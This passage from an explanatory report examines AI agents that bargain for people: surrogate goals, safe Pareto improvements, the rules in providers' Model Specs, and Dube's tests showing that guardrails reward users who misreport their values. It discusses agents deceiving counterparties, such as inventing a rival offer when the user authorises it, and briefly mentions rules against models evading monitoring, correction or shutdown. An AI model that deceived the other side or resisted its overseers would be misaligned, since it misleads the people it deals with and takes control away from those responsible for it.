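Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate it with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain. By default both countries raise armies, so two demands mean war. Alternatively, both could send only their leaders, and two demands would then do no harm. These are the countries' true payoffs:

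| | With armies | With leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to act as if two unarmed demands were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that when both demand, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

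Nobody has to predict how often the representatives would clash. In one equilibrium, each representative would make a demand a quarter of the time, so war would break out one time in 16 and each country would average 0.75. With the new instructions, each country averages 1. If the representatives would never have clashed, neither country loses anything by giving the new instructions.

Each country's instruction must depend on the other's, because a country that left its army at home while its rival did not would get −5 and the rival would get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore use the same kind of conditional commitment as the copy rule. They also assume that the representatives never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that the representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way.

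These representatives are distorted agents, because they dread an outcome that their countries don't mind. But the distortion doesn't come at the other side's expense. An agent that mirrored its country's preferences would treat two unarmed demands as harmless, which would spoil the scheme. An intent-aligned agent could carry out the scheme, because its country wants it to act as the distorted representatives do.

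Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named them in 2017. In the example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. She can now threaten to burn the money instead.

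Suppose the adverts would cost Bob $1,000, and Alice runs them whenever his agent refuses her demand, which happens 30% of the time. Bob then loses an average of $300 per threat from the adverts. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, Bob avoids this loss. Alice is no better or worse off, because she spends the same amount and the agent gives in just as often.

The scheme fails if the agent follows Bob's latest wish. When Alice threatens to burn her money, Bob would like to let her burn it, and if she expects this, she will go back to threatening him with adverts. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat when both work equally well. Bob could fix this by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the advert threat.

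Getting a language model to adopt such a goal takes more than an instruction. Oesterheld, Riché and their co-workers tested four methods on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly substitute. One method splits the task into three separate requests. The model decides whether it faces a substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original, because a model that knows no real harm will follow might be less willing to give in. With this method or additional training, the model's responses to substitute threats matched its usual responses to ordinary threats far better than with a simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects in other situations.

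Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that outsiders can sometimes pay for the improvement. Suppose two drivers each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and each loses $9. If only one dares, that driver gets $5 and the other gets $1. If both swerve, each gets $3. They agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" before they drive. If both write "dare", they both swerve instead, and each pays $12 to whoever holds a ticket. Each then ends up with $3 − $12 = −$9, the same as in a crash, so neither has a new reason to write one word or the other.

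The ticket pays $24 whenever both drivers write "dare", so they can sell it in advance. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the ticket is worth about 67 cents, and each driver gains half of that. For the scheme to work, the buyer must have no influence over the drivers, and the drivers must not make any other commitments before the sale. They also shouldn't learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thought a clash was.

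When several improvements are possible, the players can end up disagreeing again over who gets what. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared methods on randomly generated two-player games. Letting the players pay each other made improvements larger and more common, but it usually made it harder to choose among them, since every payment that helps one player costs the other.

Making conflict less harmful may also encourage it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their original demands would clash. DiGiovanni's research agenda describes one version, in which no side ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. If two agents each demand $60 of $100, each gets at least $40 instead of nothing. But an agent that has less to lose from a clash might raise its demand to $90, which would guarantee the other side only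 $10.

For this reason, the other side may join only if the agent would make the same demands whether or not the other side joined. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence. Whether the agent meets this condition may depend on the order in which its principal makes decisions. If Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal first, the agent that sets his demands has something to lose when Alice carries out a threat. If he fixes the demands first, he can set them high because he knows her threats will soon be harmless to him, and Alice has good reason to refuse the arrangement.

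## Can AI providers remove the advantage by limiting what users may configure?

Most people who send an AI agent to bargain for them use a model that a provider such as OpenAI trains and runs. The provider decides which instructions its models will follow. If providers refused to let users send tough agents, premise 1 would fail, because users could no longer choose the configuration that gives them the advantage.

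### What providers' rules allow

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). No message can override the root rules, which mostly forbid serious wrongdoing such as breaking the law or physically harming people. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from the developer who builds an app on the model, and then those from the user.

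A user can limit what her agent may do and spend, and the agent must stay within these limits even if going further seems in her best interest. If the van's buyer sets a limit of $13,000, her agent must refuse to pay $14,000, even if it can tell that she would gladly pay that much.

The rules are stricter about how the agent treats other people. It may not deceive anyone unless its instructions explicitly authorise this, and it should disrupt non-users as little as possible. But the rule about disruption concerns side effects, and a low price for the van is the purpose of the task, not a side effect. The agent also may not enforce morality, so it has little basis for refusing to press a seller hard.

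| The buyer tells her agent to | Under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| refuse any price above $13,000 | The agent must do so |
| invent a cheaper offer from another seller | This is deception, so it needs her explicit authorisation and must not break the law |
| break into the seller's email to find his minimum | The agent must refuse if this is illegal, whatever she authorises |
| ignore her if she later raises the limit | Her later instruction replaces this one |

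The last row weakens a tough agent the most. An agent that can't finish its task within the limits should also tell the user and ask for broader ones. A seller who knows this can insist on $15,000 and wait for the agent to consult the user. The user can therefore set a tough limit, but the rules make it hard for her to commit to it.

A developer could help a buyer commit to a price limit, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. For example, a negotiating app could lock the most she will pay until the talks end, so the agent wouldn't raise it even if she asked, though she could still phone the seller and offer more.

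OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes rules organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes truthfulness about what the model knows and does. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and care includes attending to the people affected and following social and professional norms. These values give an agent reason to consider the seller, but ordinary norms of bargaining let a buyer hold out for a good price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

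Faithfulness to human intent is also a weak reason to ban tough limits, because an agent that refuses to pay $14,000 because the buyer wants it to is doing what she intends. Anthropic too let people in Project Deal ask for aggressive bargaining.

The newer rules put more weight on human control, which makes commitment harder. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec under which models should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Microsoft has a similar aim. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports on a 37-page draft that focuses on keeping humans in meaningful control and is meant to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the draft was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of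 Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

### What a shared limit would achieve

If providers went further and allowed only faithful agents, the rule would work in the quantity example like an agreement between the owners to stay faithful, but one that neither could break. The owners would benefit at their customers' expense. The case for the rule is stronger in the van sale, where it would prevent failed deals and there are no customers to hurt.

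A rule that covers only some users has mixed effects. Take the version of the van sale in which two tough agents get no deal. Without any rule, 40% of agents end up tough and everyone averages $4,200. Now suppose 80% of buyers and sellers use providers that ban tough agents, and the other 20% all send tough ones:

| | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Faithful agents' principals | $4,600 |
| Tough agents' principals | $5,600 |
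| Everyone together | $4,800 |

Even a partial ban leaves people better off on average, because fewer talks fail. But those who follow it earn $1,000 less than those who don't, so they have a reason to leave.

### Switching to another provider

A principal's configuration includes her choice of model, so she can avoid one provider's rules by switching to another provider. If a strict provider offers only faithful agents and a permissive one offers any kind, the owners in the quantity example face the same choice as before. When both owners use the strict provider, either can gain $50 a round by switching to the permissive one.

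The user would stay with the strict provider if its model were worth at least $50 a round more to her in other ways. That is possible, since the choice of model affected prices in Project Deal more than aggressive instructions did. A leading provider could therefore keep an unpopular rule, but only while its lead is worth more to users than what they gain by being tough.

OpenAI relies on this kind of competition to discipline the developers who use its models. It gives them broad latitude and expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to be "less competitive in an open market". A provider with restrictive rules faces the same pressure.

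Users have a stronger reason to switch if they can't talk a model out of its limits. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested this with 20 business scenarios, each offering two options. It compared OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training and one from after. Alignment training teaches a model to follow values its provider has chosen. The trained Llama was much less likely than the untrained one to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the trained Llama, or more so.

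Park represents a provider's limit as a budget for how far a model can move from its default behaviour, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. If a model picks one of two options 90% of the time by default, making it pick both equally often takes a budget of 0.51. The required budget rises to 1.61 for a default of 99% and 2.76 for 99.9%. A strong default is therefore very hard to reverse with a prompt.

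These experiments concerned advice to managers, not bargaining, but they support the idea that a provider can impose limits its customers can't remove. Park concludes that the choice of vendor partly determines which trade-offs remain negotiable. If so, companies that want tough agents may look for a vendor whose models are tough by default.

Users could also choose an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and retrain it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz quotes Michael Roe's objection that such models have already made most of OpenAI's rules irrelevant, because everyone now has a model that will do what they ask. Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because he considers reports that open models match closed ones "greatly exaggerated".

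For a buyer who only wants a firm limit, however, the gap in capability may not matter. She could use the best agent on the market and place a short program, with no AI in it, between that agent and the seller to reject any contract above $13,000. The agent's provider could do little to prevent this.

### Misstating what you want

A provider can require its agents to serve their users' true preferences, but it usually has to ask the users what these are. Suppose one provider runs both agents in the van sale, and the agents settle halfway between the figures their users entered. If the buyer honestly enters $20,000 and the seller $10,000, the price is $15,000. If the buyer instead claims that the van is worth only $16,000 to her, the price is $13,000, the same price she got with her tough limit.

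The seller can do the same. If he claims to need at least $14,000, the price returns to $15,000. If the buyer then lowers her claim to $13,500, no price satisfies both claims and the sale fails. With tough agents banned, users compete through what they report to their agents instead of through the agents' objectives, as with the learning agents whose users gained by entering false figures.

Rules against deceiving the other side don't stop a buyer from lying to her own agent about what a van is worth to her. The agent sincerely passes on the figure she gave it, so only she has lied. A provider could check some reports, such as a firm's unit cost, against invoices, but it can't easily check how much someone values a van.

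### Why limits reward misreporting

Dube shows that limits can give users a new reason to misreport, even when nobody on the other side reacts. The argument starts from the set of actions that an agent could take after some report or other. If her honest report leads to action *a*, and the best action in this set for her is *a*\*, then

largest gain from misreporting = *U*(*a*\*) − *U*(*a*),

where *U* is her true payoff with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. Dube names the right-hand side within-range regret. The two sides are equal because every report leads to one action in the set, and every action in the set follows from at least one report. Searching for the best report is therefore the same as searching for the best action.

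Suppose an advertiser values a slot at $200, the winner pays her own bid, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. A bid of *b* dollars wins with probability *b*/300, so it earns her (200 − *b*)*b*/300 on average. Her best bid is $100, half her value, which earns her $33.33 on average.

Now the provider adds a guardrail, a limit on what the agent can do. Its agents may bid at most 40% of the value their users report. If she honestly reports $200, her agent bids $80 and earns her $32. If she reports $250, which is 1.25 times her true value, it bids $100 and earns her $33.33, so misreporting gains her $1.33. The guardrail doesn't make bidding any more cautious for users who understand it, and it reduces earnings only for those who report honestly.

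The provider could choose other caps, but each has a drawback. In the table, the agent bids half the reported value unless a cap stops it.

| Cap on bids | Bid after an honest report | Earnings from an honest report | Earnings from the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the reported value | $100 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| 40% of the reported value | $80 | $32.00 | $33.33 |
| $80, whatever the report | $80 | $32.00 | $32.00 |

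The 60% cap has no effect, while the 40% cap rewards a false report. The flat $80 cap keeps honest reporting optimal, but only because it rules out the best bid.

Dube proves that this is a trilemma. When there is a single best action, a guardrail cannot do all of the following:

- bind, so that an honest report no longer leads to the best action;
- keep honest reporting optimal;
- leave the best action within reach of some report.

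If an honest report doesn't lead to the best action but another report does, the other report gives a better result, so honesty isn't optimal.

The provider can choose only how users bear the loss. When either the 40% cap or the flat cap lowers the honest bid to $80, an honest user loses $1.33. Users can recover this loss by misreporting under the 40% cap, but they can't recover it under the flat cap. Dube shows more generally that an honest user's loss from a guardrail is at most the gain from misreporting plus the amount by which the guardrail lowers the best outcome the user can get.

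The same problem would arise if a provider tried to soften tough negotiators. Suppose its agents may exceed any price limit by 10% to save a deal. A buyer who wants a firm limit of $13,000 can still get it by entering about $11,800. But a buyer who honestly enters $20,000, the most the van is worth to her, may pay $22,000.

### A test on 25 models

In July 2026, Dube tested this prediction on 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in an auction like the one above, with instructions to maximise the client's expected gain. Dube then applied a cap, unknown to the models, that counted only 40 cents of each dollar bid above $40. For every model, Dube tried 25 reported values from $50 to $650 and compared the results for clients whose true values ranged from $100 to $300.

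Most models bid half the reported value. For a client who valued the item at $200, an honest report led to a bid of $100, which the cap cut to $64. A report of $375 led to a bid of about $188, which the cap cut to about $99, close to the ideal $100. With every model, clients gained by inflating their reports. The results were identical for 17 of the 25 models, with the best report averaging 1.76 times the true value and raising the client's earnings by $5.79 per auction.

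Such close agreement suggests that the experiment measured the cap more than the models. Any bidder that offers half the reported value would produce the same figures. Dube also imposed the cap from outside, so the results don't show how often providers' own safety training rewards misreporting.

Further tests separated the effect of the cap from other reasons to misreport. In a second-price auction, where an honest report would be best without a cap, clients of the five models Dube tested still gained by inflating their reports by an average factor of 1.54. A flat cap of $40 removed the gain from misreporting for all 25 models, but it cost clients an average of $16.20 per auction.

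The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies before or after the agent chooses. Dube gave five models a menu of permitted bids and asked them to choose the best one for the client. Four chose correctly, so their clients had no reason to misreport. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid too much. Telling the models the formula for the cap worked less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but the other three models miscalculated and served honest clients worse than they did when they knew nothing about the cap.

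A provider that wants honest users should therefore let its agents choose the best permitted action rather than alter their choices afterwards. In the van sale, an agent that knows it may not deceive the seller can look for an honest way to get a good price. If a filter instead deletes the agent's false claims, the buyer has a reason to keep rewording her instructions until a false claim gets through.

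### Misreporting and commitment are different

Dube's gain from misreporting is separate from the advantage of a tough agent, because the calculation holds rivals' behaviour fixed. In the earlier formula, this gain belongs to the part that a principal would get if her rival did not react. That part can be positive here only because the guardrail stops the agent from making its best response.

In the quantity example, when both agents are faithful, firm 1's agent has no within-range regret, so by Dube's measure its owner has no reason to misreport. Yet she earns an extra $48 by understating her cost by $12, because firm 2 reacts. In the capped auction, the advertiser gains $1.33 even though no rival reacts.

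A provider could therefore remove every gain that Dube measures by building agents that always choose the best permitted action for their users. The advantage of toughness would remain, because the argument about tougher agents already assumes that agents choose this way.

Dube leaves open what happens when everyone inflates their reports. But one of Dube's examples shows that a guardrail can do harm by changing how agents respond to each other. Two agents each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other agent does, while a stag is worth 4 to each if both hunt it and nothing to an agent that hunts it alone. A rule against hunting the stag prevents a mistake when the other agent hunts hares, but it also prevents both from hunting the stag together, which reduces their total payoff from 8 to 6. Similarly, a provider that tried to stop tough bargaining by banning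 all binding commitments would also ban the conditional commitments that can keep agents faithful.

### When a provider's rule is itself a commitment

A rule that users can't change may give users credibility they lack on their own. Suppose a provider announces that its agents never raise a price limit once talks have begun, and confirms each buyer's limit to the seller in a signed message. The van's buyer can then commit to $13,000 without special hardware. The seller has good reason to believe the provider because it would lose customers if it made exceptions, much as Schelling's insurer has a reputation to protect in later accidents. His only remaining doubt is whether the buyer will bypass the agent.

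Strict honesty rules could have a similar effect. If a provider's agents never lied, even on instruction, a seller could believe an agent that said it had no authority to pay more. The exception in OpenAI's 2025 rules makes such a claim less credible, because the seller can't see whether the buyer has authorised deception. Even an honest agent can tell the seller something false if the buyer has misinformed it.

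A public rule can also commit users to being soft. If a provider promised that its agents would accept any price their users preferred to no deal, a seller could send a tough agent that insisted on $17,000 and expect to get it, so the promise would leave the provider's customers worse off. In the price example, though, a firm gains from being soft if its rival knows about it, and a provider's published rule could make it known. Both firms would gain from such a rule, at the expense of the customers who buy from them.

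How much anyone can rely on these rules depends on whether models follow them and how long they last. OpenAI acknowledged in both the October 2025 and October 2026 versions of the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as KIberblick notes of the newer version. The company also keeps revising the document. Even a small update to a model can change what its users gain by misreporting. By Dube's upper limit, if a $1 change in any bid alters a user's payoff by at most $1, an update that moves each of two agents' bids by up to 50 cents can add at most $2 to that gain. Dube therefore proposes that certificates of honest reporting name the exact version of the agents they cover, and that providers retest once the accumulated changes become too large.
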